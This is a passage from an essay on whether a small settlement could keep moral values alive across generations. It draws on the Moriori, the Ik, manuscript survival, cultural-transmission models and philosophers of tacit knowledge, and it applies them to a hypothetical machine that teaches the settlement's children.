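The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, nearly 800 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand, also gave up some of their ancestors' practices, more because the islands made them impossible than because people forgot them. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, the islands had no large hardwood trees for traditional canoes and were too cold for sweet potatoes. The Moriori adapted, for example by planting a nut tree from elsewhere.

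They also made a moral change deliberately. Davis and Solomon, writing in New Zealand's national encyclopedia, describe Nunuku's Law, a solemn vow taken hundreds of years ago that forbade war and killing. People still quarrelled, but they fought with long, slender staffs and stopped at first blood. In a ceremony for each generation of boys, elders handed them the old weapons and explained what they were for. The boys then put the weapons back on the altar to show their commitment to the law.

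The Moriori kept their weapons, remembered what they were for, and taught children to refuse them, so their peacefulness did not come from forgetting how to fight. The law was also much easier to pass on than a craft. Anyone could understand it, everyone would have noticed a killing, and the staffs gave angry people something else to do. Henrich's model gives little reason to expect a small population to lose a practice like that.

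In November and December 1835, several hundred people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Tama and Ngāti Mutunga, landed on the islands. The Moriori welcomed and fed them. When the newcomers began to take possession of the land, the Moriori held a council at Te Awapatiki. Some wanted to resist. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that settles historical Māori and Moriori claims, the elders Torea and Tapata argued that breaking Nunuku's law would betray their ancient beliefs, and their view prevailed. The newcomers attacked as the Moriori returned to their villages. According to Māori accounts, they killed around 300 people, about one-sixth of the population. They enslaved the survivors.

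In *Moriori*, Solomon (2019) writes of his sadness and anger at what happened to his ancestors after they offered peace, food and shelter. For generations, schoolchildren in New Zealand read that the Moriori were an inferior people who had died out. In its *Crown Apology* (2020), the government apologised for spreading this myth and paid tribute to the Moriori for holding to their principles of peace.

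The Moriori case is probably among the strongest evidence that a small, isolated population can keep a value and act on it even when they suffer greatly for it. However, the claim that their law against killing held for centuries rests largely on Moriori tradition, and nobody can check whether that tradition left out some killings. The law had worked because everyone a Moriori might quarrel with had accepted it, but the newcomers had not. Armed resistance might have failed too, since the newcomers had guns.

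### Famine and the Ik

A value that can survive isolation might still fail when people are starving. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Mountain People* (1972), about the Ik of north-eastern Uganda. He lived among them in the mid-1960s, during a severe famine. He wrote that they took food from the old, turned children out to fend for themselves at about age three, and laughed at one another's suffering. In his view their morality had collapsed, and he advised the government to disperse the community.

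The linguist Bernd Heine, who later worked with the Ik, disputed much of this in 1985. He argued that Turnbull spoke their language poorly, relied on several informants who were not Ik, and mistook a farming people for hunters who had recently lost their way of life.

Cathryn Townsend and colleagues then tested Ik generosity in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) using the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. Ik players gave about as much as people elsewhere. They gave more when reminded of Ik customs of helping those in need, or of spirits that punish selfishness. The researchers accept that Turnbull may have seen real selfishness, but they attribute it to the famine and say sharing returned once people had food to share.

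Research done half a century later counts heavily against Turnbull's claim that the Ik had lost their morality. It cannot settle what he saw, though, and a game with small sums cannot show how people behave when they are starving. The simplest explanation is that the Ik went on valuing generosity through years when few of them had anything to spare, and taught it to children born afterwards.

Even extreme hunger does not affect everyone the same way. When Qitlaq's followers tried to return to Baffin Island, they ran out of game and began to starve. Two men ate the dead and then turned to murder for food. One of them attacked a young man named Merqusâq and gouged out his eye, but Merqusâq's brother rescued him. The brothers' two families waited to flee until Merqusâq could walk.

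### What survives in writing

A society can also store its values in books, which may outlast the people who practised them. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) estimated how often medieval French tales of knights, such as those about Charlemagne and King Arthur, survived. Their simulation covers 500 years in three-month steps. During the first 250 years, scribes may copy any manuscript at each step, and any manuscript may perish. After that, printing has replaced the scribes, so manuscripts can only perish.

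The copying and loss rates that best fit the surviving books imply that scribes copied the average manuscript about twice, and that half of all manuscripts were lost within 40 to 60 years. At these rates, 50 to 60 per cent of works and about 99 per cent of manuscripts disappeared. An earlier estimate, based on methods that ecologists use to count unseen species, put the losses only slightly lower.

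A work was most likely to be lost early, when very few copies existed. In a model of this kind, if a work starts as a single manuscript and copying continues, the chance that all its copies eventually perish is the loss rate divided by the copying rate. At two copies per manuscript, that chance is one in two. For a work that starts as five manuscripts, all five lines of copies would have to fail, and the chance falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Once copying stopped, even a well-known work was at risk, because each manuscript had only a 1 to 4 per cent chance of lasting another 250 years.

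A few favourite works survive in far more copies than the simulation produces, and the number of new manuscripts rose and fell with fashion and with disasters such as the Black Death, so chance does not explain everything. Camps and colleagues also find that the surviving copies of a work typically descend from a manuscript about two copies removed from the original. Scholars who compare those copies therefore cannot recover the author's exact words.

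The loss of half the tales probably did much less damage to the record of knightly values, because so many of the tales praise the same courage and loyalty. A reader can still learn from the surviving tales what a knight owed his lord, but nobody practices those duties anymore.

### Why lost morals are hard to find

Archaeologists have recovered a Tasmanian bone point about six thousand years old, but a custom of keeping promises would leave nothing to dig up. Even an institution rarely leaves a trace unless it had a building of its own. For example, the ancestors of the Inughuit, who arrived from Alaska in the thirteenth century, organised whaling around the *umialik*, a boat owner who led a crew and their families. Many of their settlements had a separate men's house, but there is little evidence of such houses after the middle of the fifteenth century. Jeppesen and colleagues conclude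 that the institution probably disappeared then, perhaps because people had run out of wood for the large boats.

The Moriori kept their law but the whalers lost an institution, and two cases are too few to say which outcome is more common. The whalers' case is also ambiguous, because people may have stopped following boat owners without changing their views on loyalty or fair shares.

Lost values would be especially hard to count. A visitor who saw streams full of char and nobody spearing them could tell that the Inughuit lacked something. If the Inughuit had also given up a moral practice, such as a duty to look after widows, the visitor would probably not have noticed.

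## Can a single teacher keep a culture going?

The Inughuit stopped building kayaks after the few people who knew how died. The settlement's three hundred children would depend on even fewer teachers, since nearly everything they learned about right and wrong would come from one machine. Henrich's threshold does not fit this case well, because his learners pick the most skilled person from a whole population. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) examines the more basic question of whether a tradition can last if each person learns it from only one other.

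### Learning from one person

In the model, a person either has a cultural trait or lacks it. Suppose the trait is the custom of hearing both sides of a quarrel before judging it. Each member of the new generation has one cultural parent, a random member of the previous generation who need not be a relative. If the parent has the custom, the learner picks it up with probability p, the fidelity of social learning. If the parent lacks it, the learner cannot pick it up.

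When a share x of one generation has the custom, a share px of the next will have it. After t generations the share is

x_t = x_0 p^t

where x_0 is the share at the start. As long as p is below 1, the custom dies out. At a fidelity of 0.9, a custom that everyone once had falls to 90 per cent in the next generation, 81 per cent in the one after and 35 per cent after ten. A larger population does not slow the decline.

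Repeated lessons do slow the loss. With n lessons from the same parent, the learner misses the custom only if every lesson fails, so the p in the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n. Two lessons at 0.9 give a fidelity of 0.99. The custom would then take about 69 generations to fall by half, or some 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. Enquist and colleagues accept that a long apprenticeship, such as a sushi chef's, may bring fidelity close to perfect. But the formula assumes that each lesson is an independent chance to learn, and lessons about conduct may not work like that. If a girl has decided that her father is a hypocrite about fairness, hearing him a second time probably won't persuade her.

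### Learning from several people

The outcome changes if the n lessons come from n different people, each a random member of the previous generation. A single attempt succeeds with probability px, so the learner misses the custom only if all n attempts fail:

x_(t+1) = 1 − (1 − p x_t)^n

While the custom is rare, the right-hand side is close to npx, so each generation multiplies the share by about np. The custom therefore spreads if

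pn > 1

and dies out otherwise. As it becomes common, more of the lessons go to people who have already learned it, and the share levels off. Enquist and colleagues prove that in a very large population the share ends at the same level wherever it began, provided that somebody had the custom.

With two parents, a trait persists only if fidelity, p, exceeds 0.5. The share of the population with the trait then settles at (2p − 1)/p², which is about 99 per cent when p is 0.9. With ten parents, a fidelity of only 0.23 keeps a trait in 90 per cent of the population.

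The parents have to be independent of each other. If a mother and father always either both have the custom or both lack it, a child who learns from both is in the same position as a child who has two lessons from one person. The ceremony in which Moriori elders taught each generation of boys to refuse the old weapons may have helped, because a boy whose own family had taught him little would still learn from the elders.

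In a small population, chance eventually eliminates any trait, even when pn is above 1. How long that takes depends heavily on fidelity, p. In simulated groups of 30 to 100 people with two parents each, a small increase in p made short-lived traits what Enquist and colleagues call virtually immortal.

Other people often help teach skills that are said to pass only from parent to child, as among the Aka, so field reports of such skills may only seem to contradict the model. In a study of the Maya that Enquist and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of sons had learned to hunt from their fathers, 13 per cent from other relatives and 23 per cent from people outside the family. Among marsh tits, the mother sings mostly just after her young have left the nest, when they are learning, and her song is almost identical to the father's.

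### Can anything make up for the losses?

A trait might persist with one parent if people who had it lived longer and so had more time to teach. If they live a times as long as others, the trait survives only if ap > 1. At a fidelity p of 0.9, the trait would have to lengthen life by more than 11 per cent to survive at all, and by 111 per cent to stay in nine people out of ten. Enquist and colleagues consider benefits of that size extremely unlikely. Many values would do worse, because keeping a promise or refusing a bribe often leaves a person worse off.

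People might also work out the custom for themselves, as when a settler who never learned to hear both sides starts doing so after a few bad judgements. But to keep the custom in 90 per cent of people at a fidelity of 0.9, nearly half of those who failed to learn it would have to discover it alone, and a custom that easy to discover would be common without any teaching.

Discovery also does little to make people agree. In the model, a problem may have several equally good solutions, and people who work alone find different ones. With one cultural parent, all the solutions end up equally common, so none becomes the custom. Enquist and colleagues simulated 100 people and six possible solutions for 300 generations. With several cultural parents, the population usually moved towards one solution, and adding a second parent had most of the effect. Agreement matters more for norms than for tools,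 because people in a dispute need the same idea of a fair hearing, while fishers can use different hooks.

Learners could instead seek out one successful person, who is more likely to have a useful trait, but the benefit is limited. Suppose each learner has ten lessons, each with a 50% chance of working. Taking all ten from one successful person is best only if having the trait makes success more than 512 times as likely. Otherwise, learners do better by taking at least some lessons from random people.

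### A teacher that never forgets

In this model, a human line of teachers fails because each pupil who misses the custom becomes a parent who cannot teach it. If every child instead learns directly from a source system that always has the custom, a failure to learn affects only that child. Enquist and colleagues did not model a permanent teacher, but their equation for learners who can always find someone with the trait has the same form. With fidelity p, the share of children who learn the custom is p in every generation, or 1 − (1 − p)^n with n lessons. At a fidelity of 0.9, the share stays at 90 per cent for as long as the system works, and a second lesson raises it to 99 per cent.

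A growing settlement might not keep every child within the machine's reach. Suppose a share s of each generation learns from it, and everyone else copies one random member of the previous generation. Extending the model to this case gives

x_(t+1) = sp + (1 − s)p x_t

and the share settles at

sp / (1 − (1 − s)p)

At a fidelity of 0.9, 82 per cent of people keep the custom if half of them reach the machine, 47 per cent if a tenth do, and 8 per cent if one in a hundred does. The result that one cultural parent makes no culture therefore does not rule out a society with a single lasting source. Even limited access to that source keeps the custom from dying out, but it may still become so rare that most people no longer expect a fair hearing from one another.

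The calculation assumes that the machine's values stay fixed. They might change if later models learned from earlier ones, and a machine that stayed fixed would keep teaching things that were out of date.

### What happens at handover?

Once the machine stops teaching, whether a custom lasts depends only on how many people each child learns from and how reliably each of them passes it on. If the machine has taught everyone, 90 per cent of adults have the custom, and each of them has a 90 per cent chance of passing it to a child they teach. When each child learns from one adult, the share with the custom falls to 81 per cent in the first generation and 31 per cent after ten. When each child learns from two, it rises above the level the machine achieved, to 96 per cent in the first generation and 98 per cent in the second.

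But the adults may be worse teachers than the machine was, because they have crops to look after and may never have taught anyone. If their fidelity were 0.45 and each child learned from two of them, pn would be 0.9. A custom that began in 95 per cent of people would fall to 67 per cent after one generation, 51 per cent after two and 41 per cent after three. The table gives the share at which each combination eventually settles in a large population.

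| Adults each child learns from | Final share at fidelity 0.9 | Final share at fidelity 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 93% |

While the machine was running, it would keep the custom common in all these cases, so a settlement where children learned from five adults would look the same as one where adults taught nothing.

A trial before handover could distinguish them. The machine might teach a minor custom, such as a way of choosing who goes first in a game, to a handful of older children and never mention it again. If the custom spread, pn would be above 1 for customs of that kind. The trial would be less reliable for norms, because a norm can fail to spread from a handful of people since nobody else expects it, but still last a long time once most people follow it.

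### One teacher or five

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman et al., 2014) compared learners who had one teacher with learners who had five. In one experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing tool, and each generation could study the work of the one before. Over ten generations, those who could observe five people combined what they saw and steadily improved, while those who could observe only one did not improve.

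A second experiment, on knot-tying, is closer to a handover because it began with trained experts. Skill declined whether learners had one teacher or five, but it declined faster with one. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five teachers did better than those with one.

These results fit the theory, but the conditions differed in more than the number of teachers. According to a later review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, each generation had one learner in the single-teacher chains and five in the others. Five learners give the next generation five attempts to choose from, so part of the advantage may have come from Henrich's mechanism. The single teacher was also a new person each generation, usually slightly worse than the last. No condition had the same expert teach all ten generations, which would be the most relevant comparison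 for a source system.

### How much does accuracy matter?

Designers of a source system could try to raise transmission fidelity or encourage the children to experiment. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared the two in a simulation. A group starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each step it invents another simple trait, combines two existing traits, modifies one, or loses one. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps, with many different rates for these four events, and scored each culture on the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits.

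The rate of loss had the largest effect, accounting for 75 per cent of the variation in the scores. Combination accounted for 30 per cent and modification for about 10 per cent, while the rate of new invention made no significant difference. These figures overlap because Lewis and Laland tested each rate separately. Complex culture developed only when losses made up 50 per cent of all events or fewer, and it became much richer when that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

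The threshold is unsurprising given how the simulation works. Every step adds or removes one trait, so a group that loses a trait at more than half of its steps will tend to run out of them. The larger finding, that loss matters most, is firmer because it held when Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently. However, the simulation doesn't include learners. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, reasoning that traits last longer when people copy accurately, and they note that no one has measured typical fidelity for any species or method of learning.

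Groups that modified their traits often but rarely lost any accumulated many poor versions and never settled on a best one. A machine that never lost information could have the same effect on a settlement's customs, unless people had a way to decide which ones to drop.

Others think culture may be able to accumulate without very accurate copying. In *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution*, Saldana, Fagot and colleagues base this suggestion on experiments in which people and other primates passed behaviour along a chain of learners.

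### Teaching people why

A source system could also teach the children general understanding, so they could work out what they had failed to learn. Yaman, Tian and Lindström studied something similar in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), using a game in which players combine objects to make new ones. Semantic knowledge here means knowing what things are like and what they are usually for. Someone who has it and finds that red paint works on a log will soon try blue paint.

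In one simulation, 100 individuals play a game, copy recipes from whoever has done best, and build an internal map of which objects resemble each other. When one dies, a newcomer inherits the map of a single parent but none of the parent's recipes or inventions, and has to make or copy everything again. Populations with both these maps and social learning discovered roughly twice as many different objects as populations with social learning alone.

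Yaman and colleagues then had 1,243 people play the same game, alone or in groups of six. Some saw pictures of things like stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. Groups that saw symbols discovered no more objects than computer programs that combined things at random, even though the players could copy one another. Copying helped individual players catch up with their group but did not increase what the group knew.

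In the simulation, each newcomer inherited understanding from only one parent, but it lasted because every individual kept adding to the map from new successes, their own or other people's. In the terms of Enquist's model, understanding raises the chance of individual discovery. If people learn from one parent with a fidelity of 0.9, raising that chance from 1 per cent to 20 per cent would increase the share of people with a trait from 9 per cent to 71 per cent.

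This gives designers a reason to have the machine explain why people should hear both sides, rather than only drill the rule. A child who knew that the first account of a quarrel is often misleading could reinvent the custom. But children might reinvent it in different ways, and somebody would still have to get them to agree on one version. Players in the game also learned at once whether a combination had worked, whereas a settler who judges a quarrel unfairly may never find out. Yaman and colleagues note that semantic knowledge includes social matters, such as the roles of teachers and students, but they tested only knowledge about objects.

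### Stability without accurate copying

All these models start from the concern that copying errors will accumulate. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that many traditions last even though people copy them badly, because the errors tend to go in the same direction. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, students usually write it correctly in their notes. They reconstruct the word from what they already know, and all repair it the same way.

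The meaning of "red" is stable for a similar reason. Human eyes and brains make one region of the spectrum stand out, so children settle on nearly the same red from different examples, without treating the first one as the standard or averaging them all. Indigo doesn't stand out in this way. Where the word's meaning is stable, this may be because people have indigo-dyed cloth around them.

Claidière and colleagues call such favoured forms attractors, and illustrate them with two pronunciations of "data". In an imaginary community, both are equally good at reproducing. But people who hear "dahta" often end up saying "dayta", which fits better with other English words, and the reverse rarely happens. "Dayta" begins as one utterance in a thousand and levels off at 86 per cent. A machine that said "dahta" to every child would work against this tendency in every generation, but nothing would oppose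 the tendency after handover.

Some evidence suggests that copying alone is too inaccurate to keep arbitrary habits going. Cognition and Culture's *What explains the stability of animal culture?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained zebrafish to escape a moving net by either a red or a yellow route. Untrained fish learned from the trained ones, then acted as models for others, and by the second generation the two groups no longer differed significantly. As of about 2010, no experiment of this kind had maintained a difference for more than 14 steps.

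Swamp sparrows are far better at keeping a tradition going. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018), in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, recorded the repertoires of 615 birds and compared them with simulated populations. They estimated that young birds learn a syllable wrongly only 1.85 per cent of the time and favour syllables that are already common. Some syllable types could last for more than 500 years. If each bird copied only one other, accuracy would not be enough to achieve this, because a loss of 1.85 per cent per generation would halve a syllable's share in about 37 generations. Conformity requires a learner to hear several singers, so this case supports Enquist as much as those who stress accurate copying.

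Claidière and colleagues accept that numbers can help, since people may cancel out errors by averaging over several models or by all copying the same ones. A source system would be the extreme case of everyone copying the same model. They say the balance between these processes and attraction has to be found separately for each tradition, and nobody has found it for the values a settlement would need. Gratitude for help might survive careless teaching, because most children may be inclined to feel it anyway. Fairness towards a rival's family seems more like indigo, and might need something in the children's surroundings to keep it steady.

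Other people could provide that support. *Identification of Learning Mechanisms in a Wild Meerkat Population* raises the possibility that human culture depends on conformity and the punishment of norm-breakers, either alongside accurate copying or instead of it. In Enquist's model, a learner who misses a custom never acquires it. But in a community where the custom is to hear both sides of a quarrel, someone who judges after hearing only one will soon get complaints from the other side and have another chance to learn.

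## Do values exist apart from the practices that carry them?

If a settler judges a quarrel after hearing one side, others will complain only if they expect a judge to hear both. If nobody expects this, the settlers may all be able to recite the machine's lesson about fair hearings but never act on it. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that moral ideas lose their meaning or their use when nobody lives by them. If they are right, a larger archive and more accurate lessons would not be enough to start a society.

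### Words that outlive their use

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opened *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined catastrophe in which the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a "Know-Nothing" movement abolishes science teaching. Later generations try to revive science from half-chapters of books, stray pages of articles and instruments that no one can use. Adults argue about relativity and children memorise parts of the periodic table, but nobody realises they aren't doing science.

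*Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* compares the society MacIntyre imagines to the one in Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks preserve scientific texts they can repeat but not fully understand. Both societies have the sentences but lack the community of working scientists whose experiments and arguments gave those sentences meaning. MacIntyre believed that moral language had lost its meaning in a similar way, so that people still say "duty" and "just" but cannot settle what follows from those words. His account of how this happened is open to dispute, but a restarted civilization would face the danger he describes even if his history were wrong.

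MacIntyre also explained how a practice teaches values, using the example of a clever seven-year-old who would rather have sweets than play chess. An adult gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. While sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. If the child comes to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as working out a hard position, cheating would take that enjoyment away. MacIntyre called these rewards internal goods. He thought that people need honesty, justice and courage to achieve such goods, and that they learn this by pursuing them with others. In the settlement, the machine's praise could work like the sweets, in which case people would stay honest only while the machine was watching.

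The source system would have much more to work from than MacIntyre's survivors. Its training text would include arguments in which people applied moral words to real cases and corrected one another. The children would be closer to the survivors, since they would have the machine's account of a moral life but no adults living one. But MacIntyre's remedy is encouraging for a small settlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes it as small-scale moral formation within communities.

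### What a cookery book leaves out

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott made a related argument in his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*. He thought every activity involves two kinds of knowledge. As Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, people can write technical knowledge down as rules, like those in a driving manual or a cookery book. Practical knowledge is what a cook uses to tell that a sauce is about to curdle. In a sentence quoted in *The Roots of Conservatism*, Oakeshott wrote that practical knowledge "exists only in practice" and that people can acquire it only by apprenticeship to a master.

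Oakeshott applied the argument to morals in another essay, *The Tower of Babel* (1948). People usually learn how to behave the way they learn their first language, by living with others who behave in a certain way. Moral ideals come later, as summaries of that behaviour. He expected people who began with the ideals to be sure how to think about them but unsure how to act.

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers that way, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not help a beginner stay on. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes Polanyi's conclusion that the rules of an art can guide people who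 already have practical knowledge of it but "cannot replace this knowledge".

Tacit knowledge also includes the ability to recognise things. Polanyi describes a psychiatrist whose students could not agree on what kind of fit a patient had suffered. According to Front Porch Republic, the psychiatrist told them that it was a true epileptic seizure, and that he could not tell them how to recognise one but they would learn with more experience. Moral judgement often depends on similar recognition. Most adults can tell a tactful offer of help from a humiliating one, but few could write down how they do it.

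Polanyi claimed that an art is lost for good if nobody uses it for a generation. This seems too strong, because a weaving technique that disappeared from Tonga came back after people studied a museum specimen. The people who revived it presumably already knew other kinds of weaving.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) applies the same ideas in economics, treating tacit knowledge as something novices learn only by working directly with experts. This suggests a problem for the settlement, even if the machine explains things well. If it settles every quarrel and divides every harvest, the children never do the work that would teach them to judge.

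Oakeshott's argument is a strong objection to restarting a society from a list of principles. It is weaker against a source system, which could watch a child handle a quarrel and comment on it the same evening, as a master does with an apprentice. But the machine would be an unusual master, because it would never have gone hungry to keep a promise, even if it had judged thousands of quarrels by the time the children grew up.

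### Why a rule does not settle its own use

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that even a perfectly stated rule leaves something out, which suggests that practical knowledge is more than a set of rules nobody has managed to write down. In his example, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as "add two up to 1000, then four up to 2000", and every example he saw fits that reading.

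The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil may misread that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that grasping a rule cannot always mean interpreting it. At some point people simply act, and what counts as following the rule depends on a practice of using it, so someone can think they are following a rule when they are not.

Suppose the machine has taught the children to share food equally, using hundreds of examples in which everyone had worked. After handover, ten people refuse to work. Some settlers go on giving equal shares to all, and others give equal shares for equal work. Both groups can truthfully say they are continuing as the machine taught them. A longer list of examples would settle this case, but another case would come up that the list did not cover.

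Philosophers disagree about whether following a rule requires a community. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), took Wittgenstein's argument to mean that nothing about one person considered alone makes a way of continuing a rule right or wrong, and that correctness depends on a community that checks its members. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that Wittgenstein required only a regular practice, which a solitary person could have. On Kripke's reading, it makes no sense to ask whether a source system considered alone applies its own values correctly, whereas Baker and Hacker's reading implies that a system could count as following its values if it applied them consistently.

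In everyday life the problem rarely arises, because nearly every human pupil goes on to 1002. People share reactions that make one continuation feel natural, much as children agree on what is red because they have similar eyes. The settlers would inherit these reactions whatever the machine did, so they would probably agree on easy cases. But human reactions to the ten who refuse to work already conflict.

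### Norms as mutual expectations

If the settlers choose equal shares, they also need to rely on one another to keep to that choice. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect. In her account, a norm for a given kind of situation exists in a group when enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it on two conditions:

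- they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation);
- they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

A value need not depend on what other people do. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong may refuse to steal even among thieves. A person who queues for water only because others do is following a norm, and will stop when the others stop queuing.

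It follows from the definition that one system can hold a value and can describe a norm with all its exceptions, but cannot have a norm by itself, any more than one person can form a queue.

The definition also leaves the source system more to do than Oakeshott's argument suggests. For Bicchieri, a norm exists once enough people are willing to follow it on those conditions, even if nobody yet does. Suppose each of the three hundred settlers would queue if at least half the others did. Nobody will queue if they all expect only a hundred people to, but everyone will if they all expect two hundred. Their values are the same in both cases, and a machine that everyone trusted could get them to queue by telling them all together that the rest had agreed to.

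Governments sometimes change behaviour by announcing a new rule. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, after a long public campaign, although hardly any Swedes had practised it at home. But a driver gains nothing by keeping to the wrong side, whereas someone who jumps a queue for water gets it sooner. People would have to keep expecting a queue after the first few jumped it, and an announcement cannot guarantee that.

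### Values ahead of their time

People sometimes hold a value that hardly anyone around them practises. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who moved to Pennsylvania in 1732, condemned slavery when many leading Quakers owned slaves. In 1738 he took a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice to their yearly meeting, stabbed it with a sword and splashed the slave-owners nearby. The Quakers expelled him. In 1776, seventeen years after his death, the same yearly meeting forbade its members to own slaves.

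Lay's case is strong evidence that a value does not have to match what most people do, but weaker evidence that a value can exist without any practice. The Quakers already believed in the equality of souls, refused to fight, and held meetings where members could challenge one another's conduct. Lay asked them to extend what they practised to people they had left out. He also had a few predecessors, including Quakers in Germantown who protested against slavery in 1688.

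A clearer counterexample would be someone who took a value from a text after growing up among people who practised nothing like it. Such a person would be hard to find, because readers bring their upbringing to what they read. Someone who learns about mercy from an ancient poem has usually already seen somebody forgiven. The settlement's children would have seen this only if the machine or another child had forgiven somebody.

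### Rebuilding a practice from a few corrections

Research on cultural evolution also offers a reply to the arguments from tacit knowledge. If experts cannot say what they know and beginners cannot see it, crafts should be lost within a few generations, yet many last for centuries. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*, explain this by supposing that the parts of a practice constrain one another.

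Their example is horse-riding. Lowered hands may go well with a relaxed back and badly with a straight one, and the rider can feel the difference. If a teacher corrects her hands, the rest of her body may therefore adjust to suit them, without the rider or the teacher knowing why.

In the model, a practice is a list of features σ_i, each of which a learner can do in one of two ways, written +1 and −1. The probability that the learner ends up with a particular combination is

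P(σ) ∝ exp(β Σ r_ij σ_i σ_j + τ Σ t_i σ_i)

The first sum measures how well the features fit together. If r_ij is positive, features i and j work better when they match, and if it is negative, they work better when they differ. β is the learner's sensitivity to this fit. The second sum covers the teacher's corrections. t_i is +1 or −1 for a feature the teacher corrects and zero for one she leaves alone, and τ is the strength of the correction.

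A practice with 30 features has over a billion combinations. Four corrections still leave about 67 million, but learners who also considered how the features fitted together reproduced the teacher's whole practice about 70 per cent of the time. Miton and DeDeo compared them with learners who copied each feature separately and got the same share of features wrong on average, about 15 per cent. Only about one in a thousand of those learners reproduced the practice exactly. They would have had to cut their error rate to about 1 per cent to do so 70 per cent of the time.

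A source system might therefore need to know only which few features of a practice to correct, which is far less than a full description. Miton and DeDeo suggest that a teacher can find these features by trial, first looking for the single correction that helps most and then for the best one to add to it. A machine with three hundred pupils could run many such trials, if it could recognise a good result.

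In the model, learners who fail also tend to fail badly, because their bad habits reinforce one another, and further teaching may not help them. If the practice passed down a single line of teachers and pupils with a 70 per cent success rate, only 3 per cent of people would still have it after ten generations. Miton and DeDeo's remedy is to teach pupils in a class. About seven in ten students learn the same practice, and if the class votes on what to teach next, the practice can last for many generations. Occasionally a worse practice wins the vote. It is usually harder to teach, so several more changes follow quickly, and the original almost never comes back except by accident.

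Their reply to Polanyi is therefore only partial. It explains how a living teacher can pass on what she cannot put into words, but it gives little hope of recovering a practice once the last teacher is gone.

Extending the model to moral practices raises another difficulty. A rider who mixes two styles can feel that something is wrong from her own muscles and the horse's response, but a judge who takes a gift runs into trouble only if other people object. In a settlement where public hearings and written reasons were already normal, a bribed judge might find a verdict hard to explain, and these habits could support honesty the way a relaxed back helps a rider keep her hands low. In a new settlement, the people who would need to object are still learning the practices too.

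### When nobody can see who is best

The claim that a norm takes more than one person is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. Kripke and his critics disagree about what following a rule means. But Oakeshott and Polanyi made claims about how people learn, and researchers can test whether children adopt a value after hearing about it or need to see others live by it.

Copying the best performer, as learners do in Henrich's model, could even work against honesty. A trader who cheats without getting caught looks more successful than an honest one, so children who copy the most successful trader could learn to cheat.

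Children may copy the majority. Chai, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Act generously when others do so*, studied 336 Chinese children in three experiments. Each child chose ten favourite stickers and could give some away anonymously. Children aged four and six gave more after watching a video in which three other children each gave away eight of their ten stickers. They also gave more after seeing three children share once each than after seeing one child share three times. Similarly, in Enquist's model, a custom survives when people learn it from several others, but not when they learn it through repeated lessons from one person.

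The children, especially the four-year-olds, were less likely to copy the majority when giving up stickers helped nobody. So even young children seem to bring some idea of what sharing is for, and the machine would have that to build on.

Punishment can also keep a norm going when nobody profits from following it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had groups of four students decide how much money to put into a common fund. Contributions rose over the rounds when players could pay to fine one another and fell when they could not. But Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms everyone, as long as people also punish those who fail to punish.

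### Acting on what one says

Children also have to decide which adults to believe. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), Henrich proposed that language let people spread beliefs they did not hold, and that learners could protect themselves by looking for credibility-enhancing displays. These are actions that a person would be unlikely to take without holding the belief. Someone who calls a mushroom safe is more convincing after eating one. Lay's refusal to eat or wear anything made by slaves was a display of this kind. Henrich thought fasting, celibacy and other religious sacrifices worked the same way, and helped to explain why communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer.

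The best test so far is a study of a solar panel campaign in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents, reported in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018). Volunteers who had panels installed through the campaign recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than volunteers who had not.

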